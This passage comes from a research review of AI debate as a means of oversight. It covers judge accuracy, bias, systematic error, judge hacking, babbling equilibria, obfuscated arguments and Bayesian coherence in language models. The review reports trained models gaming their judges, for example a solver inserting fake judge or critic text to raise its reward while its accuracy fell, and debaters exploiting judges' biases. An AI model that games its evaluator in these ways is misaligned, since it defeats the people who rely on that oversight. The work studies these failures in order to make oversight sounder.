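When the researchers asked the judge several times and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose by four percentage points in debate and fell by up to half a point in consultancy. Majority voting removes random errors but not systematic ones, so this suggests that a larger share of the judge's error was systematic in consultancy than in debate, which fits the same explanation.

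The model judges were far from Bayesian. They were overconfident in every procedure, whereas the human judges in debates were underconfident. They favoured longer arguments, sometimes believed quotations that the software had marked as unverified, and often changed their verdict when the two answers swapped places. In some cases the judge was more than 98% confident in both verdicts. The researchers had every debate judged twice, once in each order, so that the preference for one position helped each side equally. They set word limits to balance the preference for length. The 76% accuracy was therefore measured with the judge's known biases partly balanced.

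These models are several generations old, and the study has limits that Khan and colleagues acknowledge. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was access to the text, and their training had already inclined them towards honesty. The judge could also rely on verified quotations. When the researchers removed these and left only the arguments, accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could make things up more easily. Accuracy was highest when the judge saw only the quotations, so the debaters' arguments helped the wrong side more than the right one.

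### When the judge can see everything

Debate might help in such experiments only because two people searching a text find more than one person does. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether it still helps when nothing is hidden. A strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A second copy of that model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree with it. After two rounds of argument, a weaker model from the same family judges whether the solution is correct. The baseline, open consultancy, has the same proposer but no critic.

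The problems were 976 programming tasks, with hidden tests to show which solutions worked, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a post rewritten in June 2026, added competition mathematics.

They score judges by macro-F1. For each of the two labels, "correct" and "incorrect", F1 combines how often the judge is right when it applies the label with how often it applies the label to solutions that deserve it. Macro-F1 averages the two F1 scores, so a judge that approves everything scores badly even if most solutions are correct. The table gives macro-F1 out of 100. In the "solution only" column, the judge reads the solution without any argument for or against it.

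| Task, debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Gain over consultancy | Gain in plain accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 | +15.8 | +10.9 |
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 90.6 | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | +14.1 | +7.6 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 79.1 | +1.4 | +1.3 |
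| Code, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 69.0 | +15.5 | +2.5 |
| Maths, gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 74.6 | +6.4 | +5.0 |
| Maths, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 57.5 | +3.4 | +1.5 |

On logic and code, debate beat consultancy by about 16, 14 and 14 points in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. With mathematics included, debate helped in five of the eight pairings. Most of the improvement came from judges rejecting wrong solutions they would otherwise have approved. For example, a critic might supply an input on which a program fails, and the judge can then work through it.

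The maths results are weaker evidence for debate than they look. The gpt-oss judge did slightly better with the solution alone than after a debate, so in that case debate only undid the harm from one-sided advocacy. One-sided advocacy hurt even the smallest pairing, with a drop from 62.5 to 54.1 when the proposer argued for its solution.

More argument from the same side did not have the same effect as the critic. When the researchers used two independent advisers on the programming tasks, each defending its own solution, the score did not detectably change for the larger Qwen pairing and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

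### Checking a criticism or taking it on trust

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference between pairings to a threshold in the judge's ability. A judge above the threshold checks the criticism. For example, if the critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge traces the program on that input. A judge below the threshold treats the criticism as testimony, summarising what each side said and picking one. When it does try to check, it makes elementary arithmetic mistakes.

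The transcripts support this description. In the three pairings that gained on logic and code, judges who reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own 88% to 100% of the time in consultancy and 91% to 100% of the time in debate. Once a critic was present, that rate fell from 82% to 31% for the gpt-oss judge and from 67% to 53% for the smallest Qwen judge.

The threshold varies by subject, since the gpt-oss judge did better with debate than with consultancy in maths but not in code. The threshold also comes from the same few pairings that it explains, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* calls the related finding about critics a hypothesis.

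A judge can also be too capable to benefit from debate, because the critic adds nothing unless it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the two pairings that failed on code, the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. When the researchers replaced the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model, the gain on code fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did much better in consultancy while debate did no worse. A simpler prompt for the original judge had a similar effect, halving the gain to 7.3 points, which the researchers regard as the more reliable estimate for that pairing.

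Even judges above the threshold may check less than they appear to in their transcripts. On the programming tasks, the 35B Qwen judge's recall (a measure of how many solutions it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of the drop occurs because critics tend to be wrong about harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of debate's benefit probably comes from the critic's superior ability, with the judge "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. If so, little of that benefit comes from errors cancelling out.

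The design is also a weak test of the cancelling argument. The critic may agree with the proposer, and a single opening criticism worked as well as a full exchange with rebuttals. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with human debaters, commented on the post that the setup is a grader with extra scaffolding rather than adversarial debate, and that work on oversight should test the adversarial case. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their version is not adversarial and said they want to test both. Michael also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate just because debate judges divide their verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues calculated that this could explain only about one of the fourteen points for the Qwen pairing on code.

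### Judges with strong prior beliefs

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for their assigned answers, "true" and "false", over three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In consultancy, a single copy argued for an assigned answer. Each procedure had 448 sessions.

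| Human judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Among people with mainstream views, debate judges were 15.2 points more accurate than consultancy judges after the exchange. Among sceptics, the gap was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Rahman and colleagues describe the benefit of debate as larger for mainstream judges, but debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The groups differed in how they responded to the lone adviser in consultancy, who made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate.

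A lone adviser did the most harm to people who started with the correct answer. In 140 consultancy sessions, a judge who was initially right faced an adviser arguing for the wrong answer, and about half of those judges changed their minds. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions and 8.6% of debates.

The judges' probabilities were much less impressive than their verdicts. Rahman and colleagues measured them by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the judge's stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Debate judges scored 0.231 and consultancy judges 0.335. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, so debate judges did only slightly better than that and consultancy judges did worse. Both groups were overconfident, especially above 80%.

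In a separate part of the study, GPT-4o judged the debates in the role of particular participants, with their age, politics, education and beliefs about COVID-19 in its prompt. It was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew about this persona and 77.3% when they did not. Without a persona it was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges. The personas made the model more accurate, but they did not make it agree more often with the human verdicts, which it matched 66.1% of the time with a persona and 67.9% without one. The 78.5% is therefore weak evidence about how debate affects people with strong beliefs, or models that hold such beliefs rather than role-playing them.

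The 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues gives the human result some support. People became more accurate after a debate but not after consultancy, where their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant. When a judge already knows most of the answers, a debate can correct only a few errors and could turn more right answers into wrong ones.

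All of these experiments score verdicts. Nobody assigned likelihood ratios to the arguments, so there is no exact posterior to compare the judges with, and the same accuracy could come from a judge that updates half as much as it should or twice as much. The size of the update doesn't matter if people use only the verdict, but it does if someone would act on a claim only at a probability of 0.60 or more. The half-weight judge in the first example gives 0.59 when the evidence warrants 0.67, so that person would fail to act when they should.

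### Debaters that train against the judge

The debaters in these experiments followed prompts, and most had no training against the judge. Picking the most persuasive of 16 drafts, as Khan and colleagues did, selects much less strongly for arguments that exploit a judge's weaknesses than reinforcement learning does. Elasky and colleagues consider the effect of training an open question.

The main exception is the experiment in which Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems. In one version, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution and earned more when Alice earned less.

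Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Well before the end of training, almost all of its solutions contained text written as if by the judge or a critic, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With Bob, the judge stayed about as good at recognising correct solutions as it was at the start. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% in training that used the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which Kenton and colleagues consider more important because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

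In a summary of their work, Kenton and colleagues suggest that strong optimisation against any fixed judge will find the judge's flaws unless something in the training counteracts this. An opponent that learns at the same time can counteract it. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than no critic.

This is the best evidence that rivalry can protect a judge under pressure, but it required a word limit on the rivals. In early runs without one, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Even then, Bob used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject the solution for its "catastrophic" flaws. The researchers can tolerate some of this because they would discard Bob after training and keep only Alice. They also admit that a word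 limit may stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake, and that without some such restriction a debater will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. All their problems had a definite numerical answer or something close to it, and they expect that on other kinds of question a model judge may find it much harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones.

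## The case that systematic error lets the dishonest side win

The case against debate concerns judges that misweigh one side's evidence more than the other's, or that start out believing the wrong answer. If such errors recur in the same direction, a debater trained to win can learn to rely on them. Some systematic errors do not change which side wins. For example, a judge that starts from even odds and gives every piece of evidence half its proper weight still picks the better-supported side.

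### Two errors that reverse a verdict

Suppose again that the evidence for the true answer is worth ln 4 on the log-odds scale, the evidence against it is worth ln 2, and the judge starts at 0.5. The exact total is ln 4 − ln 2 = ln 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.67 for the truth. Suppose the judge weighs the first item correctly but gives the second 2.5 times the weight it deserves. The total becomes ln 4 − 2.5 ln 2 = −0.35. This puts the judge's probability for the truth at 0.41, so the judge favors the false answer.

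In the second example, the judge treats all evidence alike but starts with a probability of only 0.2 for the truth. Evidence for the truth with a likelihood ratio of 8:1 should raise this to 0.67. A judge that moves only half as far in log-odds again ends at 0.41.

| Judge's fault | Exact log-odds | Exact probability | Judge's log-odds | Judge's probability | The verdict reverses if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
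| Overweights the evidence against the truth | 2 ln 2 − ln 2 | 0.67 | 2 ln 2 − 2.5 ln 2 | 0.41 | the judge gives that evidence more than twice its weight |
| Moves half as far as it should from a prior of 0.2 | −2 ln 2 + 3 ln 2 | 0.67 | −2 ln 2 + 1.5 ln 2 | 0.41 | responsiveness is below 2/3 |

The cautious judge is not biased toward either debater. It tends to keep whatever belief it started with, so if its prior for the truth were 0.8, the same caution would make a dishonest debater's task harder. Caution is dangerous on questions where the judge's first impression is usually wrong.

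Supporters of debate can reply that the first error does harm only if it favors the dishonest side. If both debaters have evidence of the kind the judge overrates, the total log odds are 2.5 × (2 ln 2 − ln 2), so the judge gives the correct answer a probability of 0.85. The judge is then too confident, but it picks the right winner. An honest opponent might also persuade the judge to discount the overrated item. A dishonest debater gains only from errors that its opponent can neither match nor correct. Missing faulty reasoning may be one such error, because the side with the wrong answer needs faulty reasoning more.

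### Persuasive style in detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, measured how far an argument's style moves human judges when the facts stay the same. In debates about four detective stories with known culprits, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In the manipulated versions, one side tried to exploit one of four biases: the pull of early information (anchoring), a tendency to overlook logical fallacies, respect for professional jargon, or a preference for longer arguments. The researchers applied each manipulation to the truthful side in some debates and the false side in others, which let them separate the effect of style from the effect of being right.

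Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The manipulations moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Estimates for the four manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, and none was statistically significant by itself.

The 8.6 points come from debates in which the manipulation had already swayed at least one model, so they don't measure how often style sways a judge in ordinary debates. Liu and colleagues had six language models judge every manipulated debate, and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none changed it the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. The result could still understate what a trained debater would achieve, because training would select among far more attempts, and would select them by their effect on the judge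 that actually decides.

The opponent also had no chance to respond to the manipulation, because the researchers rewrote only the manipulated side's turns and kept the opponent's turns from the original debate. The opponent was therefore rebutting an argument that the judge never saw, and could not point out a fallacy or object to jargon. The experiment shows that people are susceptible to these styles, but it leaves out much of the correction that debate is supposed to provide.

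If we treat the shares of participants as probabilities, the shift from 50% to 58.6% is 0.35 in log-odds, about a third of the error that took the judge from 0.67 to 0.41 in the first calculation. An error of that size reverses the outcome only in close cases, where the evidence favours the truth by less than about 1.4 to 1.

Two further findings are suggestive but hard to interpret. The 88 participants who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Recognising a manipulation may protect a judge, but participants identified the manipulated side after giving their verdict, and some may have suspected a side because they had already decided against it. Participants were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, with the truthful side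 first in two stories and second in the other two, so some of the gap may be because two stories were easier than the others.

### Judges that start with a false belief

Carro and colleagues' comparison of human and model judges includes a test that resembles the second calculation. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of 100 questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and controlled nuclear fusion. In some conditions, the researchers included a general belief in the model judge's instructions, a true one for half the judges and a false one for the other half. For example, a judge told that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft then had to choose between two accounts of American policy on supersonic flight.

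The table shows the accuracy of one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.

| Belief in the judge's instructions | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% | 93.4% | 92% | 75% |
| False | 13.1% | 8.1% | 11% | 21% |

Debate moved this judge slightly further towards whatever it already believed. Consultancy moved it away from its starting belief, which helped when that belief was false and did harm when it was true. One explanation is that in a debate the judge always hears somebody defend the answer it already prefers. Caution alone would explain a judge that hardly moves, but if the fall from 13.1% to 8.1% is more than chance, the judge was also counting the debate as support for a false belief.

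Other judges behaved differently. Among those with false beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, which still left it wrong about four times out of five, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. But the prompt told these judges to answer from an assigned point of view and also to revise it if they met sufficiently strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a judge may have treated the two instructions as contradictory, so some of the resistance to changing views may have come from following the prompt.

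Among judges without an assigned belief, the small model Gemma-3-4B showed the clearest harm. Its accuracy fell from 72.3% before the debate to 47.5% after it, which is no better than guessing. This fits Elasky and colleagues' reply to such results, that debate helps only when the judge is above some threshold of ability. Carro and colleagues suggest that the gap between judge and debater can also be too small, as it may have been for Claude Sonnet 4.

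They also explain why their model judges gained less than those of Khan and colleagues, whose judges answered questions about stories they could not read. Debate may help most when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and much less when the judge has to give up a belief. The human judges, most of whom knew little about the topics, did improve. Those who began with low confidence gained about four percentage points more than confident ones, though the difference could be chance in a sample this small.

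### Steering the debate towards a weak spot

If a judge's errors are predictable, its average accuracy may be a poor guide to its performance against a skilled opponent. Voudouris, Witte and Akata address this in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). In a recursive debate, the debaters break a claim into smaller ones, choose one that they dispute, and repeat this until the judge can settle what remains. Judge hacking means winning by exploiting the judge's faults. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows how systematic errors could let a dishonest debater win and argues on theoretical grounds that a jury of varied judges could reduce the risk.

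The verdict in a recursive debate can depend on one small question, so a debater can gain by steering the exchange towards a question that favours it. Suppose a large argument contains 100 small questions and the judge answers 95 of them correctly. If the final question were picked at random, the judge would be right 95% of the time. But if all five errors favour the dishonest debater, and it knows where they are and can steer the exchange to one of them, it wins every time. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and his co-authors therefore consider it crucial that a judge be reliable on the worst claims a debater can reach. An honest debater can resist this steering if the rules also give it a say in which claim comes next.

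A jury helps if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each answer five of the 100 questions wrongly, and no two of them miss the same question. At least two judges are then right about every question, so a majority vote gets all 100 right. If all three miss the same five questions, the vote gets those five wrong too, and adding more judges who also miss them doesn't help.

Adding judges can make the verdict less accurate. If seven judges each have an independent 60% chance of being right about a claim, their majority is right 71% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 29% of the time, so a dishonest debater would look for claims that judges usually get wrong.

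### What happened when panels judged

Carro and colleagues tested panels of people and panels of models. When people who had read the same debate voted by majority, 62.5% of group decisions were correct, up from 43.1% when the researchers pooled the answers given before the debate. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 65.3% after the debate and 45.8% before it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards.

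Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, each assigned different beliefs, gained little from voting. Their majority decisions were 50.5% correct before the debate and 53.8% after it, a difference that could be chance. Panels of seven did no better. Votes started near 50% by design, because the researchers gave the majority of each panel a false belief half the time, so the results are less discouraging than they look. The experiment confirms that voting preserves an error most members share, but it cannot show how often members of an ordinary panel would share one.

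Discussion improved accuracy only in varied panels. In panels of seven drawn from five different models, with different personal backgrounds written into their instructions, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% during discussion. In panels of seven copies of the same model, it fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

| Panel of seven | Minority members with a true belief who gave up the right answer | Minority members with a false belief who adopted the right answer |
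|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Varied models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Among judges that were copies of each other, the false belief was harder to dislodge than the true one, even though minority members who held the true belief were more confident than those who held the false one. False positions may have been more persuasive, or the models may have taken the false instructions more seriously. Among varied judges, the true belief was harder to dislodge.

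The experiment gives the jury proposal only limited support. The varied panels differed from the others in both their models and their assigned backgrounds, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The experiment also did not test voting by varied panels, the simplest form of the proposal. Because the debaters argued for fixed statements and were not trained against the judges, the results describe average arguments rather than the most misleading ones a debater could find.

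### An equilibrium in which debaters convey nothing

A different objection applies even to a judge that makes no errors. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* proves that competitive debate always has at least one equilibrium in which the messages carry no information about the answer. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy.

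A debater's payoff is the probability that the judge picks its answer, which depends on the judge's own evidence and the messages, but not directly on whether the claim is true. A pair of strategies that is stable when the claim is true is therefore also stable when it is false, and the debaters can use it in both cases. Every message is then equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1:1 and it adds nothing to the judge's log-odds. Economists call unverifiable messages that affect payoffs only by influencing the judge "cheap talk", and an equilibrium in which they convey nothing a "babbling equilibrium".

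The theorem's conclusion is about the worst case. The judge picks the best rule it can for turning messages into verdicts, on the assumption that the debaters will settle into whichever equilibrium is worst for it. Babbling is always possible, so the judge cannot guarantee a lower error rate than it would have without the debate. It can also ignore the messages, so it need not do worse. The two error rates are therefore equal:

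worst-case error with debate = error without debate

A judge whose own evidence warrants a probability of 0.70 will be wrong 30% of the time without a debate. Under the theorem, the debaters' wish to win does not by itself guarantee a lower error rate.

The result does not establish that debaters will babble. According to the paper, it is compatible with the experiments in which debate helped, since those debaters may have reached an informative equilibrium. The proof also assumes that debaters can send the same messages whether the claim is true or false. This holds for bare assertions but not for evidence that the judge can verify, because a debater cannot produce a genuine quotation that the story does not contain, or an input that makes a correct program fail. This is a reason to expect debate to work better with checkable evidence.

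The same paper ranks competitive debate below a collaborative procedure in which both debaters try to give the judge useful information. The ranking results partly from the definitions, which use the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best one for the collaborative procedure. The collaborative procedure also assumes that the debaters want to inform the judge, which a supervisor worried about dishonest systems cannot take for granted.

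Its experiments are more troubling for debate than the theorem. Pairs of models argued about whether an answer from GPT-4 contained a mistake, and one model in each pair also acted as judge. The researchers scored the results out of 100 using F2, which combines the share of mistakes the judge found with the share of its accusations that were correct, and gives more weight to the first. In all six pairings, competitive debate scored between 2 and 57 points lower than the better of the two models working alone.

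Babbling cannot explain a drop, because an ideal judge would ignore empty messages and score as well as before. The judge must have responded to arguments that deserved no weight. Two of the pairings used GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B with their roles swapped. Debate scored 80.2 when Llama judged and 56.4 when GPT-4o-mini judged, although the two models scored almost the same alone. This difference suggests that the harm depends heavily on the judge. Both models are old by late 2026 standards, and the results may not carry over to stronger judges.

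### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Another problem arises when the honest debater knows that an argument is wrong but cannot say where. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes experiments with human debaters and judges in which dishonest debaters could build "obfuscated arguments", long arguments that were almost entirely correct but contained a fatal error. The honest debater can only reply that each step has some small chance of being false, and a dishonest debater can make the same complaint about a long, sound argument.

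Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a very large number that mathematicians know to be the product of smaller numbers but that nobody has factored. A dishonest debater picks a threshold and claims that the number has no factor below it and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. They don't expect this case to cause trouble, because a judge might see that factoring is much harder than the honest side's proof. They found it harder to tell the two kinds of argument apart in physics questions.

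An exact Bayesian judge would also struggle. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, and the judge thinks it equally likely that all of them are correct or that exactly one is false. It checks ten steps at random and finds them all correct. A sound argument would always pass this check and a flawed one would pass with probability 0.9, so the judge's probability that the argument is sound rises only from 0.50 to 0.53. To reach 0.95, it would have to check 95 of the 100 steps, so the debate would save almost no work.

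Errors by the judge make the problem worse, because a long argument requires the judge to be very precise about each step. Barnes and Christiano mapped out one honest argument and had around 30 claims with less than half the structure filled in. They note that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest debater, which they think is probably too much to ask. If an argument needs 30 independent claims to be true and each has a probability of 0.99, the whole argument has a probability of 0.74. A judge that starts at 0.5 and moves about 70% as far as it should, measured in log-odds, will answer 0.96 where the evidence warrants 0.99. Repeated across all 30 claims, that error lowers the probability of the whole argument to 0.29, which is enough to reverse the verdict.

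This limits the early theoretical hope for debate. The result that two ideal debaters could help a judge with PSPACE problems assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano now think that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust little more than the debaters could verify themselves. They would still rely on debate when an argument is short enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn it.

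Supporters have responded by trying to change the rules. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras propose a different recursive procedure. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, assigns each part a probability, so the estimator does not have to know exactly which part is false. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou report what they describe as the first complete trial of this procedure with trained agents. They matched the agents' rewards to the theory's assumptions but still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

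### Training against a weak judge

Most of the experiments above used prompted debaters. Training could make a judge's systematic errors much more harmful, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior the judge rewards. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) trained Qwen3 models on grade-school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. The judge saw only the proposed answer, not the correct one. It accepted 72% of answers at first and 94% after training, while the share that was actually correct stayed at 20%. The judge must therefore have accepted at least 65% of the wrong answers at the start and at least 92% by the end.

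Zhou's explanation is that such a judge rates how plausible a proposed answer looks, and some wrong answers look plausible. But the procedure had no opponent to point out mistakes, so the result shows how easily training can exploit a lone judge rather than how well debate works.

Kenton and colleagues also make this reply, and they support it with evidence. Their model, too, learned to fool a judge when trained alone, but training a critic alongside it greatly reduced the problem. They agree with the sceptics that convincing a model judge is often easier than solving the task, and they see an opponent as a way to narrow the gap in difficulty.

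An opponent may not remove the effect of a judge's systematic error. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train debaters on mathematical reasoning, with a weaker language model as judge. According to Carro and colleagues, the answers became more accurate, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Both can happen because an opponent can remove enough wrong answers to raise average accuracy while some kinds of argument still mislead the judge. Better accuracy is therefore poor evidence that the judge's errors have become harmless.

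The reward can also favour dishonesty when the judge makes no errors. Barnes and Christiano consider a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time, and training debaters to win teaches them to overstate. They therefore scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome. The average score is then −0.098 for the honest debater and −0.184 for the dishonest one, because the dishonest debater scores so badly in the 2% of cases where the claim is false. This correction works when the outcome eventually becomes known, but if only the judge's opinion is available, the judge's errors carry over into the score.

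## How closely language models follow Bayes' rule when the evidence is in front of them

Supporters and critics of debate disagree first about how large the judge's errors are and whether they tend to be in the same direction. The simplest way to examine these errors is in a setting without debaters, where the model sees all the relevant evidence and nobody with an interest in the answer has selected it. The naive and strategic posteriors are then the same, so there is only one exact answer. A model can miss it by starting from the wrong prior, by having a responsiveness above or below 1, or by weighing each piece of evidence properly but combining the pieces badly as they arrive over several turns.

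### Reading a model's belief

Researchers cannot observe a model's belief directly, so they infer it in one of three ways.

Researchers can measure a language model's belief in three ways. The first is to read token probabilities. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, so if a prompt ends just before the word "heads" or "tails", a researcher can look up the probabilities of those two words and rescale them to add up to 1. The second is to ask the model to state a probability as a number. The third is to have it choose an answer or accept a bet, and then work out what belief would justify the choice.

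These methods can disagree even when the model is consistent. Suppose a model has learned that a coin lands heads 75% of the time. The best guess for any single flip is heads, so a model trained to give good answers may put nearly all its token probability on "heads" when asked to predict the next one. The same model might answer 75% when asked for the probability of heads. Its choice of heads shows only that it assigns heads a higher probability than tails.

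Each method also has its own distortions. Token probabilities depend on wording, since a model may give some probability to other ways of saying the same thing. Developers of closed models often do not expose these probabilities. If the options are labelled with letters, a model may give "A" extra probability regardless of which option it labels. Stated probabilities can depend on what else the researcher asks. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) compared two models with people on questions about how likely men and women are to be pilots. Asking for likelihoods before priors and posteriors shifted the models' reported probabilities but not people's.

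*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) examines whether a model's choices follow from the probabilities it states. The paper separates this from whether the stated beliefs follow the rules of probability, since a model may act on beliefs that break those rules.

### Whether stated probabilities obey basic rules

If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7, it should give the claim's negation 0.3, a rule called complementarity. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tested this rule on seven models, using claims whose truth is uncertain. Averaged over the models, the two probabilities added up to less than 0.9 or more than 1.1 for 72% of claims.

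They also tested monotonicity, which requires a claim's probability to fall when the claim is made more specific and rise when it is made more general. The table shows GPT-4o's results on 100 claims for four ways of obtaining the probability. In the last row, the model wrote arguments for and against each claim and rated their strength, and a formula combined the ratings into a probability.

| Method | Claim and negation miss 1 by more than 10 points | More specific claim rated lower | More general claim rated higher |
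|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 59% | 66% | 74% |
| Stated number after step-by-step thinking | 56% | 66% | 79% |
| Average weighted by token probabilities | 58% | 76% | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 61% | 62% | 82% |

The monotonicity scores are probably too low, because Freedman and Toni counted a tie as a failure and models tend to state round numbers. A model that gave 70% to both versions of a claim failed. Weighting by token probabilities breaks many ties, which may be why it raised both monotonicity scores and left complementarity almost unchanged. The complementarity failures are harder to attribute to the scoring. But the measure records only the size of the discrepancy, not its direction, so it cannot show whether models tend to agree with whichever statement they are given.

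A newer test suggests that much of this incoherence arises between conversations. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three models on 30 forecasting scenarios, looking for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that look fair according to someone's own probabilities but guarantee that person a loss. If a model gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, for example, a bookmaker can sell it bets on both for a total of 1.10 and pay out only 1. When they asked for each probability in a separate conversation, almost every combination of model and probability rule produced violations more than half the time. When they asked for all the probabilities in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

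Within a single conversation, a model can see its earlier answers and make the next one fit them. The result therefore shows that newer models can apply the rules of probability, but not that they hold a stable belief. When a debate experiment judges the same exchange twice in separate calls, as Khan and colleagues did, the two verdicts may conflict.

### The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient

A model can state coherent probabilities and still update them wrongly. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes’ Theorem?*, measured the updates themselves. For two rival answers, c₁ and c₂, and a piece of evidence x, they computed two quantities from the model's token probabilities:

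expected update = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

observed update = log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)]

A model that follows Bayes' rule changes its log-odds by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient (BCC) is the correlation, across many cases, between this expected update and the model's observed update, and it ranges from −1 to 1. Imran and colleagues had GPT-4o write 6,460 cases in ten subject categories and used them to test base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants.

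| Model family | Parameters (billions) | BCC | Fitted slope (responsiveness) | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| Pythia | 0.21 | 0.505 | 0.340 | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 | 0.658 | 0.381 | 73.8% |
| GPT-2 | 1.61 | 0.595 | 0.329 | 67.9% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 | 0.594 | 0.295 | 70.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 | 0.667 | 0.390 | 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 8.03 | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
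| Falcon 3 | 10.31 | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% |
| Pythia | 12.00 | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14.77 | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

Larger models had higher coefficients. Across all the models, the correlation between the BCC and the logarithm of the number of parameters was 0.906.

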